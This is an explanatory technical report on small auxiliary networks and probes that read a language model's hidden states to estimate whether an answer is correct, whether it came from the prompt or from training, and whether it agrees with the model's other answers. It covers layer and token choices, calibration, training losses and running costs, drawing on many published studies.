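# Auxiliary networks that read confidence, source and consistency from a language model's hidden states

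## Hidden states, auxiliary networks and the three signals

An auxiliary network is a small neural network that reads the internal numbers of a much larger language model and outputs a number about the model's answer. A confidence signal estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. A source signal estimates whether the answer's content came from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. A consistency signal estimates how far the answer agrees with the model's other answers, or with what the model represents elsewhere.

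The practical problem is that a language model's false answers are usually as fluent as its true ones. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, start from a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a traveller 90 days to claim a bereavement fare, under a rule that did not exist. The airline was liable for the misinformation. Brink and colleagues argue that it could have checked the reply against its official policy if it had known where the reply came from.

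### From tokens to a next-token distribution

The language models in this report are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

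Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest in place. In slightly simplified notation, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give the update as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is a token's hidden state after layer ℓ. The term a(ℓ) comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, and f(ℓ) comes from a feed-forward network that works on each token's vector separately. Attention looks only backwards. The last token of a prompt is therefore the only one whose hidden state can draw on the whole prompt, which is why so many auxiliary networks read that token, or the last token of the finished answer.

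After the final layer, L, the model turns the last token's hidden state into probabilities:

p = softmax(W · LN(h(L)))

LN (layer normalisation) rescales the vector. The matrix W has one row for every token in the vocabulary, so multiplying W by the rescaled vector gives each possible next token a score. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. With only three possible tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token from the resulting next-token distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

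### Reading a hidden state from outside

The simplest auxiliary network is a probe, usually a single linear layer:

s = σ(w · h + b)

It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the products and an offset b, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has 4,097 learned values, compared with billions in the language model. Some auxiliary networks are larger. One that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023 to classify statements as true or false has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). In most of this work the language model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the auxiliary network learns. Attaching the network then changes nothing in what the model writes until somebody uses the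 signal.

The method comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a network without letting that training change the network itself. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Work on truth and self-knowledge in language models followed from 2022. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, added a classification head to language models and trained them to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, judged before it has proposed any answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that needs no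 labels. It pairs each question with the answers "Yes" and "No", and searches the hidden states of a frozen model for a direction along which the two get opposite values. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier followed in 2023.

Alain and Bengio also explained why their probes did better on deeper layers, even though a deeper layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. The layers rearrange the information until a simple classifier can use it. Lombardo and colleagues found something similar in language models. They trained a linear correction for each layer and then applied the model's own output step. At the first layer, this ranked the token that the model would finally predict first about 20% of the time, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. Without the correction, the output step recovered almost nothing until the last layers. So a successful probe shows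 that information is present in a form that a small network can extract, but not that the model uses it. Kirin (2026) stresses this distinction in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, comparing a probe to a stethoscope.

### What token probabilities leave open

Some questions don't require an auxiliary network because the model's output probabilities already measure its confidence well. When a multiple-choice question displays lettered options, the whole answer is one token, and Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities their largest models gave the letters matched how often those letters were correct.

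For open-ended questions, this correspondence can fail in both directions. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear how to get from token probabilities to a confidence in the shared meaning. Several different answers may also be correct, and they then have to share a total probability of one, an effect that *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) derives from the way training works. A right answer can therefore have a low probability. A wrong answer can also have a very high probability, because each token's probability is conditional on everything before it, so once a model has made an error in its working, the wrong result that follows from it is almost certain.

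Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, formally distinguish likelihood from confidence. The likelihood of an answer y to a prompt x, P(y | x), is the product of the answer's token probabilities. Confidence, P(correct | x, y), is the probability that the answer is correct given the prompt and the answer. Pretraining fits likelihood without requiring the model to estimate confidence.

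Token probabilities still carry some of the information. Ma and colleagues tested this in mathematical question answering. For every pairing of model and dataset, they got better-calibrated estimates by combining the probabilities of all the tokens, including the reasoning, than by using the answer tokens alone. An auxiliary network therefore has to beat an output-side baseline, which is a predictor that uses only the prompt, the generated text, its token probabilities and repeated samples.

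A single next-token distribution is even harder to interpret for source and consistency. A model that copies a year from its prompt and a model that recalls the same year from training can produce the same distribution. Telling the two apart from outside requires running the model again with an altered prompt, and measuring agreement between answers requires sampling several of them. Auxiliary networks are appealing partly because they might read both source and consistency from a single run.

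### One question, two years

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked language models questions with and without a passage containing the answer, and then altered the passage. One question was in what year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of the House Administration Committee, a committee of the US House of Representatives. The correct year is 1976. Without a passage GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, answered 1975. With a passage its answers were these:

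| Year in the passage | GPT-4o's answer | Where the answer matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 (correct) | 1976 | the passage |
| 1965 | 1965 | the passage |
| 1987 | 1977 | neither |
| 1899 | 1975 | the answer without a passage |
| 2053 | 1975 | the answer without a passage |

Contextual knowledge is the information in the model's prompt, and parametric knowledge is the information stored in its weights. Here the two disagree, and in four of the five rows both are wrong.

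In the second row, an ideal confidence signal would be close to 0, since 1965 is false. The source signal should still point to the passage, because attribution, as Brink and colleagues describe it, concerns whether the model relied on the intended source and leaves open whether the output is true. The token probabilities might be very high, because copying a year from the prompt is easy, and a user who took them for confidence would then trust a false date. Ten more samples might also all give 1965.

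The fourth row separates the signals differently. The model repeated the year it had given without any passage instead of answering 1899. Suppose it gives 1975 in all fifteen samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual measure of agreement as the share of samples that match the majority answer, which here is 15/15, or 1. The answer is still false, and nothing in the prompt supports it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term self-consistent error for a wrong answer that has the same meaning in every sample, and reports that such errors did not become rarer as models grew. Agreement between samples is only one kind of consistency. A model can also be inconsistent by giving a date and then, when the question is asked in another form, accepting a statement that rules the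 date out. Or its middle layers can favour one year while its last layer produces another.

The first row is the hardest to classify by source. The passage and the answer both give 1976, and since GPT-4o gave 1975 on its own, the passage very probably supplied the year. If a model had learned 1976 in training, the agreement would not show where its answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, therefore distinguish support from source, because a passage can agree with a claim that it did not produce. They test for source by replacing the value everywhere in the passages, including titles, and asking again. If the model gives the new value, the answer came from the context. If it repeats the old answer, the answer came from memory. If it gives neither value, or both, they discard the case. Under this rule, the change to 1965 settles the source for the Thompson question.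 The change to 1899 shows that the source assigned to an answer depends partly on the test. The model then answers 1975, which is neither the new value nor the old answer, so the rule discards the case, even though the match with GPT-4o's unaided reply points plainly to memory.

The signals are distinct but not independent. Wu and colleagues found that the less probability a model gave to its unaided answer, the more often it adopted the passage's answer. A network trained to detect reliance on the prompt may therefore partly be detecting low confidence in the unaided answer.

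### Ranking and calibration

Two properties decide how good a signal is, and the measures of one are blind to the other.

The first is ranking, or whether correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The pairwise definition in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) is easier to work with than the curve. It compares every correct answer with every incorrect one, and each pair counts as 1 if the correct answer has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average over all pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same calculation works for a source signal, with answers from memory, for example, in place of the correct ones.

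Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the answers with a score of 0.8, 80% should be correct, and likewise for every other score. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

Suppose a probe scores six answers. The three correct ones get 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the three wrong ones get 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91. Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But the average score is 0.95 and only half the answers are correct. With all six in one bin, the calibration error is 0.45, and a user who acts on every answer scored above 0.9 acts on three wrong ones. Scores can also be too low. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025)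 gives the example of a model whose scores never rise above 0.001 but which could still rank its answers perfectly.

If all six answers get a score of 0.5, calibration is perfect, but the signal can't separate right answers from wrong ones, because every pair is tied and AUROC is 0.5. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) reports a similar result for a baseline that used only the model's accuracy on the training questions. On a set of open questions, this baseline had an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.50. On the French questions in that set, the paper's trained probe had a worse ECE, 0.12, but a higher AUROC, 0.82.

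Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, so one can fit a correction on labelled answers without damaging the ranking. Ma and colleagues often needed as few as 50 examples, although a correction fitted on one dataset did not always suit another, because calibration depends on the population of questions. Order-preserving rescaling cannot improve a bad ranking, so if wrong answers score above right ones, the signal itself has to change.

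## How the auxiliary network is built and trained

Even a short prompt produces thousands of hidden states, so building an auxiliary network starts with choosing which layer and tokens to read and, if there are several tokens, how to combine their hidden states. These choices can matter as much as the choice of network.

### Which layer

How well a probe works can depend heavily on which layer it reads. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, had answered correctly. The probe's AUROC was 0.620 on the final layer and 0.956 on the best layer. But in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) compared five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from the last to the sixteenth from the end, on mathematics problems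 and found that none was clearly best.

There is no general rule for choosing which layer to read, so builders either try every layer or use a default. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) puts its probe at 95% of the model's depth, which is layer 30 of 32, and *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same position. Builders who try every layer need a separate set of validation questions to choose the best one, because if they choose from 32 layers using the test questions, some of the winner's lead will be due to luck.

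Training can also choose the layer. Each layer k gets a learned number λ(k), and softmax turns these numbers into weights:

α(k) = exp(λ(k)) / Σⱼ exp(λ(j))

h̄ = Σₖ α(k) · h(k)

The weighted average h̄ then goes into a probe. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) also computes layer weights, but instead of averaging the layers, it scales each layer's vector by its weight and passes the sequence of vectors to a small transformer. The earlier *InternalInspector I2* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) stacks the last input token's hidden state, attention output and feed-forward output from every layer. For a model with 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, that makes 393,216 numbers per answer.

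### Which tokens, and how to pool them

Auxiliary networks usually read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) reads both, because a signal at the end of the prompt means that the model's state predicts a failure before the model starts to answer, whereas one at the end of the answer may reflect what the model wrote.

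Reading the hidden state before the model starts its answer can work well. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the last prompt token predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass, with a mean AUROC of 0.881 across 444 tasks. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so such a probe may partly be picking up the length of the task description. In mathematics, Piotrowski and colleagues got their best results from the last tokens of the answer, but the first few tokens also did better than chance.

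The simplest way to use the whole answer is to average its hidden states into one vector. *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages only over the answer's tokens and leaves out the passage and the question, because they are the same whether the answer is faithful or not. Another option is to score every token and keep the highest score, which suits long answers with one invented name, but the probe must then learn from individual tokens too. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a probe to last tokens, used it to score every token, and found that taking the highest score did worse than reading the last token alone.

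Attention pooling learns which tokens to favour. It compares a learned vector q, the query, with each token's hidden state h(t):

β(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σᵤ exp(q · h(u))

h̄ = Σₜ β(t) · h(t)

*ReLope* (2026) uses one query for all inputs and initialises it near zero. This makes the weights almost equal, so training starts close to a plain average and moves away from it only where that helps. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), this kind of pooling requires storing only a running average and a running normaliser for each query during generation, and the total compute grows in proportion to the length of the text.

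### Which form of network

The linear probe from the previous section, s = σ(w · h + b), has d + 1 learned values for a hidden size of d. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts a layer of m units in between:

s = σ(v · ReLU(U·h + b) + c)

U is a matrix with m rows, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network respond to combinations that no single weighted sum can express. It has m(d + 2) + 1 learned values. For a hidden size of 4,096, the options compare as follows:

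| Network | Learned values |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one hidden state | 4,097 |
| Softmax weights over 32 layers, then a linear probe | 4,129 |
| Attention pooling with one query, then a linear probe | 8,193 |
| MLP with 16 hidden units | 65,569 |
| MLP with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units | 1,090,049 |

A wider input can double the size of the largest of these networks. A detector in *OpenHalDet* (2026) has the same three hidden layers, but its input concatenates the last token's state with the average state across the answer, which brings it to about 2.1 million values at this hidden size.

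*Grounding Probes* gives a reason to use a linear probe, which recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly. A multilayer probe can compute the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the language model. This matters much less to an operator who only wants to catch errors than to a researcher who wants to know what the model represents.

Larger networks can detect hallucinations better. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on the same hidden states. An MLP that read the average over all layers and tokens had a test AUROC of 0.744, while a transformer that processed the tokens within each layer and then processed across layers had 0.858. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of size, because averaging all layers is a crude baseline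 and none of the five networks was a linear probe on one well-chosen layer.

### Gnosis

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built Gnosis, one of the more elaborate auxiliary networks. It has about 5 million parameters and outputs the probability that a frozen model's answer is correct. It reads the final layer's hidden state for every token of the prompt and the answer, along with the model's attention maps. Each transformer layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and each head's map is a square grid of weights that records how much every token drew on every earlier one.

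Both inputs vary with the length of the text, so Gnosis first shrinks them to a fixed size. It pools the sequence of hidden states to 192 positions and each attention map to a grid of 256 by 256. Two encoders then work separately:

- The hidden-state encoder, with 2.6 million values, slides small filters along the 192 positions to pick up local patterns. Attention layers then relate all the positions to each other and condense them into one vector.
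- The attention encoder, with 1.4 million values, summarises each map in two ways. A small image-recognition network processes it as a picture, and a set of fixed statistics measures, for example, how spread out the attention is and how much of it stays on nearby tokens. The encoder arranges these summaries by layer and head, mixes them along both directions and condenses them into a second vector.

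A small MLP combines the two vectors into the final probability. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate Gnosis for each of five models on competition mathematics and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They then tested it on new questions of both kinds and on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions that played no part in the training. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
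|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

These figures exclude answers from which no final result could be extracted. This removed 5% to 36% of the mathematics cases, depending on the model.

On Qwen3 1.7B, an MLP that read only the final answer token had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 on the three sets. Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that correctness is a property of the whole course of an answer. In their ablations, an MLP given the average of all the final-layer states had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.92 for the full hidden-state encoder, so seeing the whole answer isn't enough by itself.

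Adding the attention maps helped in mathematics, where either encoder alone reached 0.92 and the two together reached 0.95. On TriviaQA, the hidden states alone reached 0.87 and adding the maps didn't change that, so a system for short factual questions could probably omit them.

Gnosis also did well against much larger judges, though the paper's abstract overstates this by calling it consistently better. On TriviaQA, it beat two 8-billion-parameter reward models (models trained to score answers) for every language model tested. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model prompted to grade the answers, beat Gnosis on gpt-oss-20B's mathematics answers (0.92 to 0.85) and on Qwen3 1.7B's trivia answers (0.90 to 0.87).

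Two further results suggest that the signal isn't limited to one narrow setting. Gnosis was trained only on complete answers, but it came close to its full accuracy with just the first 40% of an answer. The version trained on Qwen3 1.7B also scored mathematics answers from the 4B Thinking model with an AUROC of 0.93. Its calibration error was 0.18, however, compared with 0.05 for the version trained on the 4B model itself. Transfer worked less well between models with different answering styles.

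### LiLaVe

Systems that generate several answers and pick one often rely on a verifier, a second model that scores each answer. The verifier is usually a large language model, but Piotrowski and colleagues' LiLaVe, short for "lightweight latent verifier", uses decision trees that run on an ordinary processor.

LiLaVe takes the hidden states of an answer's last 16 tokens at five layers, 80 states in total. A set of boosted decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, scores every state separately, given its layer and position. LiLaVe outputs the average of the 80 scores. The trees did better than logistic regression and two small neural networks, although the neural networks were tuned only lightly.

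For each dataset, LiLaVe was trained on about 5,000 answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to 1,000 questions at a mixture of five temperatures. (Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is.) Its AUROC was 0.86 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.88 on the harder MATH500. Adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's last tokens gave 0.78 and 0.67. The better of two full-sized verifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on more than 250,000 examples, scored only slightly higher than LiLaVe, at 0.88 and 0.90.

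LiLaVe did less well when the training data were unsuitable. Gemma 2 2B solved only about 5% of the MATH problems, which left too few correct answers to learn from, and LiLaVe's AUROC there was 0.53. A version trained on Llama's MATH answers also scored 0.53 on simple linear equations, while one trained on GSM8K scored 0.87.

### Training, step by step

The language model answers a set of training questions, and the builder saves its hidden states. For Gnosis, Ghasemabadi and Niu generated two answers to each of about 14,000 mathematics problems and one to each of 40,000 trivia questions. On GSM8K, LiLaVe did better when trained on the more varied answers sampled at higher temperatures, perhaps because the same question then yields both right and wrong answers.

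**Label them.** When a question has a short reference answer, a program can compare the two. Other cases need weak supervision, which means labels from imperfect automatic sources in place of human annotators. Salehmohamed and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7B questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which had no answer in the passage, and labelled the responses in two ways. The first was a series of rules:

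1. If a reference answer appears word for word in the response, the response counts as grounded.
2. Otherwise, a small language model turns both into vectors, and a similarity of at least 0.72 counts as grounded.
3. If the question has no answer in the passage, only a response such as "not stated" counts as grounded.

The second method used another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to judge whether the passage supported the response. The two methods tended to disagree about responses that were close to the reference answer but went beyond the passage. Mistral's verdicts were the labels for both training and testing the networks. The networks' AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 therefore measure how well they predict those verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

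Obeso and colleagues labeled long answers by having Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for every name, date and citation, and they checked these labels more directly. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In texts with 904 planted errors, the procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Labels for a source signal require altered prompts, which a later section describes.

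All the answers to one question must go into the same part of the data. LiLaVe has about 400 hidden states per training question, from five answers with 80 states each. If a random split put some of them in the test set, the network could score well by recognising the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) and Kirin both group their data by question for cross-validation.

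Shortcuts can remain even after a clean split. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier given only the words of the answer, without the passage or question, reached an AUROC of 0.84 on one benchmark before they filtered it.

**Minimise a loss.** With a label y of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and a score s, the two usual losses are

cross-entropy = −[y · log s + (1 − y) · log(1 − s)]

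squared error = (y − s)²

Cross-entropy and squared error both train the network to output the probability that an answer is correct. Suppose that a share π of the answers that look alike to the network are correct, and that it gives them all the score s. Their average squared error is π(1 − s)² + (1 − π)s². Its slope, 2(s − π), is zero at s = π, and cross-entropy has its minimum at the same point. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer with a score of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6 under cross-entropy and 0.98 under squared error. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained a single linear layer with squared error on 4,000 examples, and also tried focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already gets right.

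In long answers, an annotator may mark all of "born in 2002" as false when only the last digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine a loss on every token with a loss on the highest-scoring token in each marked phrase, and give the second loss more weight as training proceeds.

Many builders give the rarer class more weight so that the network doesn't ignore it, but this distorts the probabilities. If each hallucination counts four times, for example, answers with a true hallucination risk of 20% get a score of 50%. Recalibrating the network on held-out answers can correct this. Salehmohamed and colleagues used weights of this kind, which may partly explain why their calibration errors on the test set ranged from 0.10 to 0.21.

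The repair is to fit two numbers, a and c, on labelled answers that the network hasn't seen:

s′ = σ(a · log(s / (1 − s)) + c)

In the example, a = 1 and c = −log 4 turn 50% back into 20%. Temperature scaling, a common method that fits only a, can't do this because it always leaves a score of 50% unchanged. As long as a is positive, the ranking of the scores stays the same.

### When gradients reach the language model

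Training uses gradients to adjust each learned value in the direction that reduces the loss. When the language model is frozen, the gradients stop at its hidden states, so it has to process each answer only once.

If the gradients continue into the language model, the model can learn to produce hidden states that are easier for the auxiliary network to read. Obeso and colleagues tested this with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the model's layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on long factual answers rose from 0.854 with a linear probe to 0.894 with adapters.

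The cost is that the model's answers change as well. To limit the change, one can add a penalty for departing from the original next-token distributions:

total loss = (1 − λ) · probe loss + λ · KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the new distributions are from the old ones. With λ = 0.5, it fell to 0.0046 and the AUROC was still 0.890. In a comparison judged by GPT-4.1, the modified model's answers beat the original's 52.8% of the time. Most of the gain therefore remained, with little change in behaviour. However, because the model was modified, the probe no longer shows that the information was readable in the original model. A later section covers the further step of training the model to act on the signal.

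### Running cost

Once the language model has computed its hidden states, reading them takes very little time. Salehmohamed and colleagues measured 4.33 seconds to generate an answer and between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds to run their networks, so even the slowest network added less than 0.2% to the generation time.

Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times the computation of sampling one, and the extra computation doesn't reliably give a better signal. Obeso and colleagues compared their linear probe with semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.87 and semantic entropy's was 0.71. In mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, the two were almost level, at 0.845 and 0.852.

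A separate judge is slower because it has to read the whole answer again. For answers of up to 24,000 tokens, Gnosis took 25 milliseconds and a reward model with 8 billion parameters took 2,465 milliseconds. LiLaVe scored 1,319 saved answers in 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while a verifier based on a language model needed almost 20 minutes on a graphics processor. Piotrowski and colleagues point out that this 350-fold advantage shrinks to at most twofold when the time to generate the answers is included.

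Attention maps take much more memory than the other inputs. Volodichev and colleagues calculate that the maps of one layer with 32 heads fill about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 or more. Fast implementations of attention avoid storing these maps, but a network like Gnosis needs them as input. Its own computation stays constant as the text gets longer, while the size of the maps grows with the square of the text's length. Volodichev and colleagues instead compute summary statistics of the maps while the model runs. For Qwen3 8B, this increased the time to read a text by 16% at 2,000 tokens and by 1.4% at 35,000.

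An operator who can't see a commercial model's hidden states can feed its finished answer to a small open model and probe that model instead, which takes one extra pass through the small model. Volodichev and colleagues tested this with four Qwen3 models on three benchmarks for judging whether a passage supports an answer. In all twelve combinations, a probe on the small model's hidden states and attention detected unsupported answers better than the same model did when prompted to judge them.

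## Confidence: the chance that an answer is right

Gnosis and LiLaVe both estimate P(correct | x, y), the probability that a particular answer y to a prompt x is right. Other quantities are also called confidence, and they can have very different values for the same answer.

One of them is the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σₜ p(t) · log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 1 bit when two tokens have half each. It measures uncertainty about the next token only, so a model that splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "It's" has an entropy of 1 bit, even though both can begin the same answer.

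A model can also state its confidence as text, such as "80%". *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared this stated confidence with linear probes in five open models. On factual, logical and mathematical questions, the best probe's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.15 higher than that of stated confidence.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues defined two more quantities in 2022. To measure one of them, P(True), they showed a model a question and one of its own answers, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to option (A), so measuring it requires no auxiliary network. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples mainly improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped more with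 short answers than with long ones such as programs.

P(IK) belongs to the question. It is the average of the confidence over all the answers that the model might sample:

P(IK | x) = Σᵧ P(y | x) · P(correct | x, y)

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. The score that minimizes cross-entropy for that question is then 0.67. An ideal confidence signal for individual answers would be close to 1 for the 20 right answers and close to 0 for the 10 wrong ones. P(IK) can therefore help decide whether a question is worth attempting, but not which of two answers to keep.

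They fine-tuned the whole language model along with the new classification head, so their results don't show what a frozen model's hidden states contain. The AUROCs for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
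| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A classifier trained on trivia did well on arithmetic but little better than chance on story completion. The scores were also often poorly calibrated on the new tasks, mostly because they were too low.

P(IK) also depends on what the prompt contains. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the score was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. A high score therefore does not show whether the answer will come from contextual or parametric knowledge. The score can also be high without either kind of knowledge if a guess is likely to be right. For example, a model asked to name a composite number up to 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks a number in that range at random.

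Kadavath and colleagues also point out that the classifier could be learning how hard a question is in general. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The effect was small, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the score.

### An early true/false classifier

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements to train and test their classifier. The statements covered six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and most came from tables of facts. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing the 1 with a number from another row. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the classifier couldn't succeed by learning the facts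 of one topic.

Half the sentences were true, and the auxiliary network's average accuracy in judging them was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever of five layers did best on the test topics. Prompting OPT-6.7B with a few examples to judge the sentences gave an accuracy of only 54%.

The paper's comparison with sentence probability shows why the two should be kept apart:

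| Statement | Truth | Probability of the sentence | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | false | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| The world is round and rotates | true | 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.62 |
| Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player | true, misspelt | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.71 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketeer | true, rare word | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.05 |

The false claim about the Earth was almost 18,000 times as probable as the true one, presumably because people often write it. The classifier judged both claims correctly but failed on the rare word, which suggests that it too depends on familiar phrasing.

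The classifier did less well on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself. The best layer's AUROC was 0.76, but a cut-off of 0.5 gave an accuracy of only 64%, because most plausible sentences scored above 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. So the classifier's ranking of sentences carried over better than its calibration. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same kind of classifier on altered versions of statements and concluded that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance.

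### Ignorance or open-ended text

A language model may assign a token low probability because it lacks the relevant fact or because the text has many acceptable continuations. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, call the first case epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty.

Their example is the Swedish lake Vänern. Suppose a model continues "Vänern is the largest lake in" with "Sweden" (probability 0.4), "Norway" (0.4) or "Europe" (0.2), and continues "Sweden has beautiful" with "landscapes", "cities" or "people" at the same three probabilities. The entropy is 1.52 bits in both cases, but only the first sentence is at risk of being false. More training could remove the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

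Nobody has the true probabilities of ordinary text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model in their place. They labelled tokens for LLaMA 7B with the help of LLaMA 65B:

1. They ran both models on Wikipedia articles that were too new to be in the training data.
2. They kept tokens at which the small model's entropy fell in a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits. Without this step, a probe could score well by reporting the small model's own entropy, because the two models' entropies rise and fall together.
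3. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If it lay in the same band as the small model's, they labelled it aleatoric. They dropped the cases in between.
4. They balanced the two classes, and also balanced which token came just before, since a full stop, for example, usually leads to high entropy.

A linear probe on the small model's hidden states then distinguished the classes with an AUROC above 0.9. Without retraining, it scored 0.88 on Stack Exchange posts, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.79 on code. This transfer is the best evidence that the probe had learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia.

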